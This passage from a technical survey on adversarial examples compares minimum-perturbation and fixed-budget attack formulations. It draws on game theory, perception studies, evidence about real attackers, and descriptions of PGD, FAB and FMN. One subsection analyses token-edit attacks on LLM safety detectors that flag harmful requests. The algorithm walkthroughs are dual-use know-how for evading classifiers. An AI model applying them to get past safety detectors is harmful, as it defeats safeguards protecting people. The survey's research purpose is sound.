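The average margin and the smallest margin both come from zero-sum games over distance, but a different model scores best on each. The average is the appropriate measure when the attacker has to attack both inputs, and the smallest margin when the attacker can choose which to attack, since they will pick the easier one.

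Average margin can also increase without protecting against any likely attack. If model A's second input had a margin of 2.5 instead of 3, the average would drop to 1.3, but an attacker with a budget of 2 would fail on that input either way. A defender who knows the attacker's budget is better served by the error rate at that budget. Otherwise, the defender has to judge which budgets are likely, and average margin implicitly treats every unit of distance as equally valuable.

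### What coupled constraints do to the order of play

In the margin game, the defender's choice of θ determines which perturbations satisfy L(θ, x + δ, y) ≥ τ. Because of this coupled constraint, one of the most useful facts about zero-sum games no longer holds.

Suppose one player chooses x to minimise f(x, y) and the other chooses y to maximise it. If each player's options are fixed, then:

max over y of [ min over x of f ] ≤ min over x of [ max over y of f ]

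The maximising player moves first on the left side of the inequality and second on the right. The inequality means that moving second never hurts, because the second player has the same options and also knows what the opponent did.

Tsaknakis, Hong and Zhang (2021), in *Minimax Problems with Coupled Linear Constraints*, show that moving first can be an advantage when the first move restricts what the second player can do. In their example, one player chooses x to minimise x² − y² and the other chooses y to maximise it. Both numbers must lie between 0 and 1, and x + y must equal 1. If x is chosen first, y has to be 1 − x, so the objective becomes 2x − 1, and the minimising player chooses x = 0 and gets −1. If y is chosen first, the objective becomes 1 − 2y, and the maximising player chooses y = 0 and gets 1. Each player wants to go first because the first move leaves the opponent only one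 legal reply. Without the constraint x + y = 1, both players would choose 0 and the value would be 0 in either order.

The same thing happens with a classifier that has one feature. Suppose the feature's value is 0 for some input, and the model misclassifies that input whenever the feature is at least θ. The defender chooses θ between 1 and 2, the attacker adds δ between 1 and 2, and the attack must succeed, so δ ≥ θ. If the defender moves first and chooses θ = 2, the attacker must add 2. If the attacker moves first and chooses δ = 1, the defender must choose θ = 1 to satisfy the constraint, and the distance is 1.

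But it makes no sense to require the defender to let the attack succeed. A real defender would answer δ = 1 with θ = 2, and the attack would fail. If a failed attack counts as an infinite distance, an attacker who moves first has to choose δ = 2, and the order of moves no longer matters in this example. So the inequality fails partly because the success condition constrains whoever moves second.

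The margin game is well defined when the defender moves first, as in adversarial training, because the requirement that the perturbation cause an error then falls on the attacker. Difficulties arise when someone reverses the order to simplify the problem, or applies a standard minimax algorithm, which assumes that each player's options don't depend on the other's choice.

### How hard the coupled problem is

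Coupling can also make an easy problem hard. Without coupling, algorithms can solve a problem in polynomial time if its objective is strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y, meaning that it curves upwards in x and downwards in y at least as fast as some parabola. Tsaknakis and colleagues prove that adding a linear coupled constraint makes such problems NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for all of them would imply P = NP.

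In their one-dimensional example, the objective is x² − ½xy − 4y², with x between 0 and 1, y between −1 and 1, and x − 2y = 0. The constraint forces y = x/2, and substituting this gives −x²/4. For the minimising player, the original objective curves upwards in x, but after accounting for the reply it curves downwards, so its minimum is at an edge of the allowed range. With n variables between 0 and 1, the minimum is at one of 2ⁿ corners, and finding the right corner is NP-hard for general quadratic functions of this kind.

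The theorem shows that a convex-concave objective isn't enough to make the coupled problem tractable. This doesn't mean that maximising margins is harder than standard adversarial training for neural networks. The theorem compares problems that would be easy without coupling, and training a network against a fixed-budget attacker isn't one of them, because the network's loss is neither convex in its parameters nor concave in the perturbation.

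Tsaknakis and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty for violating it. The minimising player chooses x and the weight of the penalty together, and the maximising player chooses y freely but is penalised for violations. They prove that the new problem has the same solutions as the original if the objective is strongly concave in y and some further conditions hold. In tests on an attacker who tries to raise the cost of sending flow through a network, their method produced stronger attacks than three alternatives.

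*A Single-Loop Penalty-based Algorithm for Stochastic Minimax Optimization with Nonlinear Coupled Constraints* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a problem with two variables on each side where moving the constraints into the objective creates a false solution. The point x = (0, 0) satisfies the usual first-order conditions but isn't a local minimum of the original problem, whose true solution is near (−1.05, −1.05). Three earlier methods, including one by Tsaknakis and colleagues, ended at the false solution from some starting points.

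Cao and colleagues' algorithm, SPACO, instead subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared violation, plus a small term that keeps the maximising player's best reply unique. It alternates between the players, one step each, while gradually increasing the penalty and shrinking the extra term. SPACO reached the true solution from every starting point they tried on a grid with a spacing of 0.1.

Their guarantees don't extend to attacks on neural networks, because they require the constraint to be convex in the maximising player's variable. For the margin game, this means the loss has to be concave in δ, which is true of a linear model with two classes but not of a typical network. The guarantees also require that at least one reply is always possible, so every model the defender might choose must have a successful attack against it.

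Abolfazli and colleagues' 2025 method allows both players' objectives to be nonconvex, but it puts no constraints on the attacker's variable, so a budget or a loss threshold would have to be added to the attack objective as a penalty. It also replaces the attacker's optimisation with the condition that the gradient is zero, which a poor attack can satisfy.

### Smallest attack against best defence on a power grid

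The margin game is easier to solve when the defender's problem has a simple structure. Chevalier and Wheeler (2025), in *Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbations that Render DC-OPF Infeasible*, study a version of it for electricity grids. Operators use a linear program called DC optimal power flow (DC-OPF) to choose generator outputs that meet demand without exceeding the limits of the generators and lines. The attack is the smallest change in demand, measured in the ℓ2 norm, beyond which no choice of outputs can do this. Swings in renewable generation can have much the same effect as a deliberate attack.

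Chevalier and Wheeler's defender commits in advance to a rule that adjusts the generators linearly as demand changes. The aim is a rule that works for every change up to the largest possible size. A real operator can respond more flexibly, so Chevalier and Wheeler use the rule only to prove that a safe response exists.

The size of any successful attack is then an upper bound on the size of the smallest successful attack, and the size that any working defence rule can handle is a lower bound. If the two sizes match, both the attack and the rule are optimal.

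Comparing attacks with defences was much more effective than searching for attacks alone. A general-purpose solver that searched only for the smallest attack usually found a good candidate but couldn't prove that nothing smaller existed. After 30 minutes, its proven lower bound was still zero for six of seven test grids. The comparison determined the size of the smallest attack to within 1% for six of the seven, and the matching solutions appeared in less than half a second.

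The exception was the largest grid, with 118 nodes. The smallest known attack had a squared size of 0.580, but the best linear rule could handle attacks only up to 0.409. Without squaring, these sizes are about 0.76 and 0.64. The solver proved that no linear rule could do better, but it couldn't rule out an attack smaller than 0.580. The gap might therefore come from an imperfect search for attacks, or from requiring the defender to use a linear rule.

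Chevalier and Wheeler prove that the gap closes if all the demand changes smaller than the attack fit inside a simplex (a triangle in two dimensions, a tetrahedron in three) whose corners the operator can also handle. They suspect the result holds more widely but haven't proved it.

### Equilibria in fixed-budget games

Fixed-budget games avoid coupled constraints, but they may still lack a pure Nash equilibrium, in which the defender uses one model, the attacker uses one plan for perturbing inputs, and neither can gain by switching. Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether one exists, mostly because they gave the attacker different incentives.

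In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog prove that a pure equilibrium exists for two-class problems when the defender can draw any decision boundary and the attacker is constrained only by the perturbation budget. The attacker perturbs the two classes to make them as hard to tell apart as possible, and the defender uses the best classifier for the perturbed classes. The term "pure" is slightly misleading because the attacker chooses distributions of perturbed inputs and may perturb copies of the same input differently.

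*Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) keeps the game zero-sum even when the attacker is penalized for changing inputs. The penalty depends either on how many inputs the attacker moves or on how far they move on average. It is subtracted from the attacker's payoff and added to the defender's, so the game remains zero-sum. With the distance penalty, the attacker moves an input to the decision boundary if the boundary is within the budget and otherwise leaves the input alone, just like a minimum-perturbation attacker who gives up when the boundary is too far away.

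Pinot and colleagues prove that no pure equilibrium exists with either penalty. Once the attacker has moved inputs to the boundary, the defender does best to relabel the area they came from. The attacker's old moves are then no longer the best ones, so the attacker changes them and the defender has to respond again. Without a penalty, the attacker can keep pushing every input as far as the budget allows, including inputs that can't reach the boundary. In their example with two bell-shaped classes, the equilibrium depends on these useless moves, so even a slight preference for smaller perturbations destroys it.

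If no single model is stable, the defender can randomise. Pinot and colleagues prove that a random choice between two classifiers can do better in the worst case than any single classifier. The second classifier is the best reply to the attack on the first, so an attack that works on one tends to fail on the other. In a small example with eight points open to attack, adversarial training reduces the number to seven, and randomising reduces the expected number of successful attacks to 6.5.

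They also tried a randomised pair on CIFAR-10. It kept 55% accuracy under a PGD attack designed for it, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training, but its accuracy without an attack was lower (80% against 83%). I would treat the theorem as stronger evidence than the experiment, because a better attack could reduce the 55%. They acknowledge that their method provides no certified accuracy, and they leave open whether the game has an equilibrium when both sides randomise.

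Even when a pure equilibrium exists, training may not find it. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies linear classifiers with an ℓ∞ budget and an attacker who faces no penalty for larger perturbations within that budget. Suppose a feature averages 0.01 in the positive class and −0.01 in the negative class, and the budget is 0.02. If the defender gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts it by the full budget, and the averages become −0.01 and 0.01. The defender then retrains to a negative weight. The attacker responds by shifting the original averages the other way, to 0.03 and −0.03, and the defender makes the weight positive again.

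At equilibrium, the attacker shifts the feature by only 0.01, which makes both averages zero. The feature then carries no useful signal, so the defender ignores it. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium in their game has the same classifier, which gives zero weight to all features whose averages are within the budget. But if each side keeps responding optimally to the other's last move, the weights may never converge.

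They tested this on artificial data with 2,000 features like the one above and one robust feature that was right 70% of the time. The alternating method reached 100% ordinary accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. When they substituted the formula for the worst perturbation into the loss and minimised the result directly, both accuracies were 70%. But the failure depends on how completely the defender responds. In a test on handwritten zeros and ones, the two methods were about equally robust when the defender took one gradient step per round, but the alternating method was less robust with two or more. Adversarial training of large networks usually takes small steps, so this cycling may affect it less than the theorem suggests.

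### When the attacker weighs reward against detection

Real defenders also have losses that attackers don't care about, such as false alarms. These losses make the game non-zero-sum, though that doesn't always matter.

In Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio's *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, an attacker chooses among attacks with different rewards and is penalized if the defender detects the attack. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, plus a false-alarm penalty for flagging innocent users, so the two payoffs add up to minus the false-alarm penalty. The attacker can't affect that penalty, so adding it to the attacker's payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing either player's best replies or the equilibria.

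Suppose one attack has a payoff of 4, another has a payoff of 1, and detection lowers the attacker's payoff by 6. A fifth of users are attackers, a false alarm lowers the defender's payoff by 3, and innocent users resemble the high-reward attack 30% of the time. If the defender never flags behavior that resembles the high-reward attack, attackers will always use that attack, and flagging becomes worthwhile. If the defender always flags it, attackers will switch to the other attack, and the defender will raise false alarms without catching anyone. At equilibrium, the defender flags this behavior half the time, and attackers use the high-reward attack 60% of the time. Both attacks then have an average payoff of 1.

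With more than two attacks, the defender can choose at random among thresholds, each of which flags every attack above a certain reward. Dritsoula and colleagues assume that attackers keep their reward even when caught. That fits a malicious app that makes money before it is removed, but not a spam message that the filter blocks before anyone sees it.

Adding a harmless term works because the players in this game move simultaneously. It can fail when the defender moves first, as in adversarial training. For example, if the attacker gains 1 for each error and loses 0.3 for each unit of distance, it has a net gain from attacking any input to model A or B. Both models then have a 100% error rate, so a defender who counts only errors has no reason to prefer either. If the defender also gains what the attacker loses for distance, model A is better, because the attacker's average net gain is 0.535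 against A and 0.7 against B.

In simultaneous play, that credit wouldn't affect the defender's choice of model, because the defender would compare the models against a fixed attack. When the defender moves first, the choice of model changes how far the attacker has to go, so the credit changes which model looks best. Pinot and colleagues give the defender this kind of credit in a formula where the defender moves first. By making the game zero-sum, they therefore make a substantive claim about what the defender values, because a defender who only wants fewer errors is playing a different game.

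## Do attackers seek the smallest change? The argument, studies of viewers and observed attacks

Stealthy attackers arguably want the smallest change that succeeds. Once the model has made the mistake, a worse one brings them no extra benefit, but every further change to the input makes someone more likely to notice. People who notice an attack can often stop it by ordinary means. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives the example of detaining someone who wears a disguise at an airport.

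A fixed-budget attacker has no such reason to stop early, so in the earlier linear example it moved the input twice as far as necessary.

The minimum-perturbation form also avoids an arbitrary ε. A researcher who sets a budget of 8/255 has to explain why it isn't 6/255 or 12/255, whereas a search for the smallest perturbation has a natural stopping point at the decision boundary. Researchers still have to choose a norm, and few give a good reason for it. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in attacks. About a fifth of those 27 assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, half followed earlier papers, and the rest gave no justification.

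In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) prefer the minimum-perturbation form because it is convenient for evaluation, but their preference isn't evidence about what attackers want.

### When the smallest change is too small

A small change can undo an attack that only just crosses the boundary. The two-pixel image from the first section has the loss 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ − 1, and its smallest successful ℓ2 perturbation changes the pixels from 0.5 to 0.62 and 0.66. Image files usually store 256 levels per colour value, so saving the image rounds the pixels to 158/255 and 168/255. The loss drops to about −0.006, and the model classifies the image correctly again.

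A slightly higher loss threshold fixes this. Rounding moves each pixel by at most 1/510, which lowers the loss by less than 0.014. If the attacker requires a loss of 0.02 instead of 0, the attack still works after rounding, and the perturbation has to grow only from 0.2 to 0.204.

An attacker who can't inspect the target model may design the perturbation on a different model and hope that it also fools the target. Such transfer can require a much higher threshold. Carlini and Wagner tested this on MNIST by requiring the wrong class to lead by a set amount, which is the threshold τ on the logit-margin loss. Transfer between undefended networks became more likely as the required lead grew, and nearly every attack transferred at a lead of about 20. Attacks on a network with a defence called defensive distillation needed a lead of about 40. These numbers don't apply to other models, whose scores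 may be on a different scale.

Physical attacks also need some margin beyond the smallest change that works. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that a subtly altered road sign may not fool the deployed system, and that such alterations are hard to make work under different lighting, viewing angles and image sizes.

An attacker who needs this reserve can still look for the smallest perturbation that reaches a higher τ. But this formulation then loses one of its advantages, because a τ of 20 is as arbitrary as an ε of 8/255. The attacker also has to guess how high τ must be for the target.

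Another objection is that if people can't see changes below a certain size, all of those changes are equally safe for the attacker. The attacker might as well use the whole allowance to make success more likely, as a fixed-budget attacker does.

Which form fits better therefore depends on how quickly the chances of success and of being noticed rise with the size of the change. The example below illustrates this with the linear model with two features, using invented probabilities and treating success and being noticed as independent.

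| | Size 1 (loss 0) | Size 1.5 (loss 2.5) | Size 2 (loss 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the attack works on the target | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Chance that someone notices | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Chance that it works unnoticed | 45% | 64% | 47.5% |
| The same, if the attack always works | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| The same, if nobody can see changes up to size 2 | 50% | 80% | 95% |

An attacker who is certain to succeed should make the smallest change, and one who is certain to go unnoticed should make the largest. If neither is certain, the middle of these three choices is best. The largest-error form can describe that choice with a budget of 1.5, and the smallest-perturbation form can describe it with a threshold of 2.5. To set the budget, the attacker needs to know how much change people will overlook, and to set the threshold, how much loss the target requires.

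### Do norms measure what people notice?

The stealth argument also assumes that a smaller norm means a less noticeable change. Sharif and colleagues tested a related assumption, that images close together under a norm look alike to people. Across three online studies, 399 participants each labelled 25 small images. One group saw the originals and another saw attacks designed to fool only a neural network. A third group saw images about as close to the originals as those attacks, but designed to fool people as well.

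| Norm and dataset | Participants | Size of change | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on attacks aimed at the network | Accuracy on attacks also aimed at people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, MNIST | 201 | 4% to 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | 99 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 | 99 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The ℓ0 result is the most striking. A member of the team edited the digits by hand, changing fewer than one pixel in twenty, and people then read almost all of them as something else. A network that agrees with those people is counted as wrong only because the edited digits keep their original labels.

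The CIFAR-10 results are less informative about the budgets commonly used today. An ℓ∞ change of 0.1 is about three times the common budget of 8/255, and an ℓ2 change of 6 is twelve times the 0.5 at which Pintor and colleagues evaluate one robust model. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller changes might not fool people. They also measured whether people could still name the object, and viewers may notice that something is wrong with a picture at a much smaller change than it takes to make them misname the object.

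Norms can also fail by assigning a large distance to a change that people barely notice. Sharif and colleagues describe two CIFAR-10 images that looked much the same after small shifts and rotations, although at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values in each had changed. The ℓ∞ distance was at least 0.87 out of a possible 1. An attacker who minimises a pixel norm would never choose such a change, even if it fooled the classifier.

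In *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019), Jordan, Manoj and colleagues combined small spatial changes with small pixel changes. The combined attacks caused far more mistakes than either kind alone at the same perceptual distortion, though software, not human viewers, estimated the distortion. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives examples of both failures and concludes that no single norm captures everything people use to judge similarity.

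Sen and colleagues measured more directly when people notice a change. They recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed all the attention checks. Each participant started with an unaltered photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a change until it was just noticeable. They could also go back to the original.

Pixel norms ignore where in an image a change is made, which can affect how easily people notice it. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat photograph, either scattered at random or concentrated around the eyes. When each value changes by the same amount, every pixel norm gives these two changes the same size. But the median participant noticed the scattered change once each value had changed by 62 levels out of 255, and the change around the eyes at 37 levels, presumably because people look at the eyes first.

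The ℓ3 norm came closest of all the measures they tried to predicting what people noticed, but it left a lot of variation unexplained. Structural similarity (SSIM), a common measure of image quality, also failed their test.

Other studies also found norms unsuitable but differ on what should replace them. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 participants picked the images closest to an original. Their choices were consistent with one another but differed from a ranking by ℓ1 distance. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) found norms unsuitable and recommended image-quality measures instead. Sen and colleagues' result for SSIM, one such measure, is a reason for caution. So is Sharif and colleagues' finding that two pictures of different animals had an SSIM of 0.89, where 1 means identical.

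An attacker could still want the least noticeable change, but the smallest ℓ2 or ℓ∞ perturbation may not be it. The attacker could keep the minimum-perturbation formulation and replace the norm with a better measure of visibility, but none of these studies found a measure that fits human judgements well.

### Are the usual budgets invisible?

People who can compare an altered image with the original can notice changes within the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels out of 255. In Sen and colleagues' panda photograph, the median participant noticed a change to a central square at 6 levels. When the change covered the whole image, the median rose to 9.5, probably because the square's visible edge was gone.

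People were more sensitive to the patterns that attacks produce. The median participant noticed the perturbation from the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, when its ℓ1 size was about 1.07 million, an average of about 4 levels for each of the photograph's 268,203 colour values. The attack changes nearly every value by the same amount, so most values changed by about 4 levels, which is about half the usual budget.

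For the macaw photograph, the median participant noticed a PGD perturbation at an ℓ2 size of about 1,049 (on the 0 to 255 scale), but noticed a uniform change to the whole image only at about 4,402. At an ℓ2 budget between these values, most participants would notice the PGD perturbation but not the uniform change.

Sen and colleagues' participants were looking for changes and could check the original, so they probably noticed more than an ordinary viewer would. The photographs were also much larger than CIFAR-10 images. Even so, the results weaken the idea that a fixed budget represents the limit of human perception. On the cat photograph, the median participant noticed a change to a small rectangle at 35 levels and to a large square at 12, so a single ε can't match both limits.

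A newer survey, *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco et al., 2025), showed participants ordinary images together with versions altered by attacks that don't need access to a model's gradients. More than half described the images from two attacks, SimBA and the ℓ∞ version of Square Attack, as "very much visible". But images from a version of SimBA that alters spatial frequencies instead of individual pixels received ratings very similar to those of the originals.

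Participants who had never heard of adversarial examples were more suspicious of the images in general. The comparison with unaltered images is therefore important, because people asked to look for tampering may report it where there is none.

Experiments like these can show which changes an attacker might hide from a particular kind of viewer, but not whether real attackers face such a viewer or would care if the viewer noticed the change.

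### What real attackers appear to want

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make changes that people couldn't notice, and found no compelling example. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video, but the audience is on the attacker's side and will tolerate cropping or footage filmed off a television screen. A spammer can design an image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. Malware has to keep working, but its author can change almost everything else about it.

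Even when people might be watching, small perturbations may not be the attacker's best option. Researchers often motivate their work with a subtly altered stop sign that a self-driving car misreads. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could cover the sign or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. They also think an attacker trying to get past a checkpoint with both a face-recognition system and a guard would prefer a good disguise that fools both to a pair of glasses that fools only the software.

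These examples count against both attack problems, because both measure how far the attacker moves from a given input x. Gilmer and colleagues object to treating an attacker's preference for subtle changes as a strict limit, but they don't claim that attackers are indifferent to being noticed. A less noticeable attack is easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone detects it. An attacker who prefers subtle changes but will make obvious ones if necessary resembles the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 model, who weighs the cost of each change against the value of getting through.

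Gilmer and colleagues describe their examples as sketches and say they don't fully understand every system involved. The examples show that attackers have other options, but not how often attackers use them.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of actual attacks in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 samples, which human experts had to check.

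Apruzzese and colleagues found that the vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found simple tricks that attackers have used for decades and no sign that anyone had used gradients.

The detector was uncertain about these pages, which means they were close to its decision boundary, where a minimum-perturbation attack also ends. But a detector can also be uncertain about a page because the page is unfamiliar. Only uncertain cases went to the experts, so the sample leaves out any page that the detector confidently accepted as safe. It therefore can't show how many attackers stop near the boundary and how many go far beyond it.

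The lack of evidence doesn't prove that attackers never use gradients, because researchers can't always tell from a finished web page how someone designed it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients, but write that "we cannot prove it (yet)".

A 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible gives better evidence that attackers care about things that neither ‖δ‖ nor the loss measures, such as time. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-placed team used 608 queries and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their expertise in the field. An attacker short of time might prefer the third-placed team's approach, even though it took more queries.

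Cheaper optimisation might not change this much. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious signature, not optimising an adversarial example. Attackers may also have to get past more than one model. Facebook's spam detector, for example, has four layers that combine machine learning with other methods, and its early layers block attacks that need many queries.

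Researchers staged some of the attacks that appear in published lists of real-world attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases drawn mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some of these cases, academics attacked realistic or even live systems without malicious intent, and it isn't clear who would have a malicious reason to do the same. Such a demonstration can show that an attack works, but the researchers chose its objective, so it is poor evidence of what criminals want.

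*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reaches a similar view for network intrusion detection. It argues that a real attacker can't see a deployed detector's gradients and that these systems aren't built for outsiders to query. It describes blind changes, made without any knowledge of the model, as the most practical attacks. An attacker working blind can't solve for the smallest perturbation or the largest error, because both require information about the loss. The paper also states that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients, but it takes this claim from earlier work by Apruzzese and others.

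### When a small edit changes the meaning of a text

For text, researchers often measure the size of a change by counting edited tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model processes. This creates a problem similar to the one with the hand-edited digits, because changing a few tokens can change what a text means.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, use this to put an upper limit on how strong a guarantee based on token counts can be. For a safety detector that has to flag harmful requests, let K be the smallest number of tokens whose information someone would have to remove to make the request harmless. If the harm depends on both an action and its target, and each is one token, then K is 2. Replacing a word with a synonym doesn't count, because the information is still there.

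By definition, some edit of K tokens makes the request harmless. A correct detector should not flag that version, so it can flag every edited version of the request only if edits are limited to at most K − 1 tokens. In the example, that limit is one token.

Chen and colleagues estimated this limit for 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set. By their own annotations, K − 1 averaged 2.12 tokens. They also calculated guarantees for detectors that average their verdicts over many randomly altered copies of a request. The best average guarantee for a detector based on GPT-4o was 2.02 tokens, which left little room for improvement on these short requests.

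Longer texts can have higher limits. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, the estimated limit rose to 14.60 tokens, because an editor would have to remove the harmful content from every copy. The best average guarantee with Llama-3-8B rose to only 6.84. Much of that gap comes from their method, whose random alterations affect every token equally and so are more likely to remove important information.

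The K − 1 limit applies only to detectors that judge the meaning correctly. A detector that flags everything would have an unlimited guarantee, but it would also flag requests that an edit had made harmless.

The same problem affects an attacker who searches for the smallest edit that gets a request past the detector. That edit might remove the harmful part, in which case the detector is right to accept the request and the attacker doesn't get what they wanted. A useful search has to require that the request keep its meaning, and neither a token budget nor a threshold on the detector's loss guarantees that.

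## Experiments that compare the two kinds of attack

Attacks on neural networks rarely find the exact optimum, so the choice between the two problems can affect the result, even though an exact solution to one would determine the solution to the other. The algorithms also share many techniques, which makes it hard to tell how much of any difference comes from that choice.

### Projected gradient descent

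The standard fixed-budget attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats one update:

δ ← P(δ + step size × gradient of the loss)

P is a projection, which replaces a perturbation outside the budget with the nearest one inside it. Under ℓ∞, it reduces any pixel change larger than ε to ε. Under ℓ2, it scales the whole perturbation down to size ε. The attack also clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.

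In the two-pixel example, the loss is 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ − 1 and the ℓ2 budget is 0.3. If each step has length 0.2, the first gives (0.12, 0.16), which is on the decision boundary. The second gives (0.24, 0.32), which has size 0.4, so the projection shrinks it to (0.18, 0.24). The loss there is 0.5, the most this budget allows, and further steps leave the perturbation unchanged.

In a neural network the gradient changes from point to point, so the result depends on the step size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, tried six step sizes for each norm and chose a tenth of the budget for ℓ∞, a quarter for ℓ2 and half for ℓ1. A popular variant, Auto-PGD (APGD), adds momentum and adjusts the step size automatically. Researchers often restart these attacks from several random points and keep the best result.

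### Three ways to search for the smallest change

Carlini and Wagner's attack uses the penalty form and finds the weight λ by binary search, raising it after a failure and lowering it after a success. Each new value requires another run. When Pintor and colleagues tested the attack, they allowed nine rounds of search with up to 250 steps each.

Croce and Hein's Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) has no weight to tune. At each step, it approximates the model as linear around the current image, which turns the boundary with each wrong class into a flat surface. It picks the nearest of these surfaces and finds the point on it closest to the current image and the point on it closest to the original. The next image is a weighted average of these two points, pushed slightly further to make sure it crosses the real boundary.

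The second point is the main improvement over DeepFool, an earlier attack that also approximates the model as linear. DeepFool uses only the point closest to the current image, so it can drift further from the original than necessary. It also stops as soon as it finds a misclassified image, whereas FAB then moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues.

Pintor and colleagues' Fast Minimum-norm attack (FMN) alternates between moving the perturbation and resizing its budget:

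1. Start with δ = 0 and a budget of 0.
2. Compute the logit-margin loss at x + δ and its gradient.
3. If the model is right and no attempt has succeeded yet, estimate the distance to the boundary by dividing minus the loss by the dual norm of the gradient. Set the budget to the current size of δ plus that distance.
4. If the model is right but an earlier attempt succeeded, raise the budget by a small percentage.
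5. If the model is wrong, save δ if it is the smallest success so far. Then lower the budget by a small percentage, or to the size of the smallest success if that is lower still.
6. Take one PGD step within the new budget.
7. Reduce the step size and the percentage, and go back to step 2. After the last round, return the smallest success.

For the two-pixel image under ℓ2, the loss starts at −1 and the gradient has length 5, so the first estimate of the distance is 0.2, which is exact because the model is linear. A long enough PGD step then reaches the boundary at (0.12, 0.16), and later budgets fall above and below 0.2 by ever smaller amounts.

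On many networks, FMN came within 10% of its final perturbation size after 10 to 30 queries, although one MNIST network took 631 queries under the ℓ1 norm.

Step 6 is one iteration of a fixed-budget attack, so FMN solves the minimum-perturbation problem by running PGD with a changing budget. An earlier attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), does the same but only for the ℓ2 norm.

### Why the smallest change is harder to find

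PGD works well because projecting onto a perturbation budget is easy. To find a minimum perturbation, PGD would have to project onto the set of images that the model gets wrong. Finding the nearest such image to the original is the minimum-perturbation problem itself, so PGD can't use this projection as a quick step. Liang and colleagues explain that existing attacks get around this constraint with penalties or linear approximations, and that a penalty method may return an image that doesn't fool the model.

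Cinà and colleagues add that a minimum-perturbation attack must find an error and then make the perturbation as small as possible. A fixed-budget attacker who only needs an error can stop after finding one.

The difference is practical, though, and both problems are hard to solve exactly. Croce and Hein note that finding the smallest perturbation is NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers. A perfect fixed-budget attack on the logit-margin loss could find that perturbation by binary search over the budget, so the fixed-budget problem must be hard too.

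### Direct comparisons with PGD

Croce and Hein compared FAB with PGD on nine models, three for each of three datasets. They gave PGD 1.5 times as many iterations because each FAB iteration needs three passes through the network and each PGD iteration needs two. The table gives average robust accuracy over five perturbation budgets per model, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Restricted ImageNet is a version of the ImageNet photograph collection with fewer classes.

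| Norm | PGD, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | FAB, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | PGD, Restricted ImageNet | FAB, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 49.5% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 38.1% |
| ℓ2 | 44.9% | 35.6% | 31.8% | 33.2% |
| ℓ∞ | 46.1% | 45.5% | 26.9% | 27.8% |

FAB was much stronger under ℓ1 and ℓ2 on the small images, but PGD was slightly stronger under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ on the larger ones. Part of FAB's lead came from an MNIST network whose gradients gave PGD little useful information. Croce and Hein report that FAB was still best on most measures when they left out the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks on that network.

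The attacks also used different losses. PGD maximised cross-entropy, while FAB used differences between logits. In another test, on a supposedly robust CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 90.2% under PGD and only 0.3% under FAB. The network's scores were so large that the cross-entropy gradient had effectively vanished. When Croce and Hein divided all the scores by a million, which doesn't change any prediction, PGD's figure fell to 12.9%, and a larger step size reduced it to 2.5%. These changes closed almost the whole gap while PGD was still solving the fixed-budget problem. Robey and colleagues' BETA attack also keeps the budget fixed and changes the loss.

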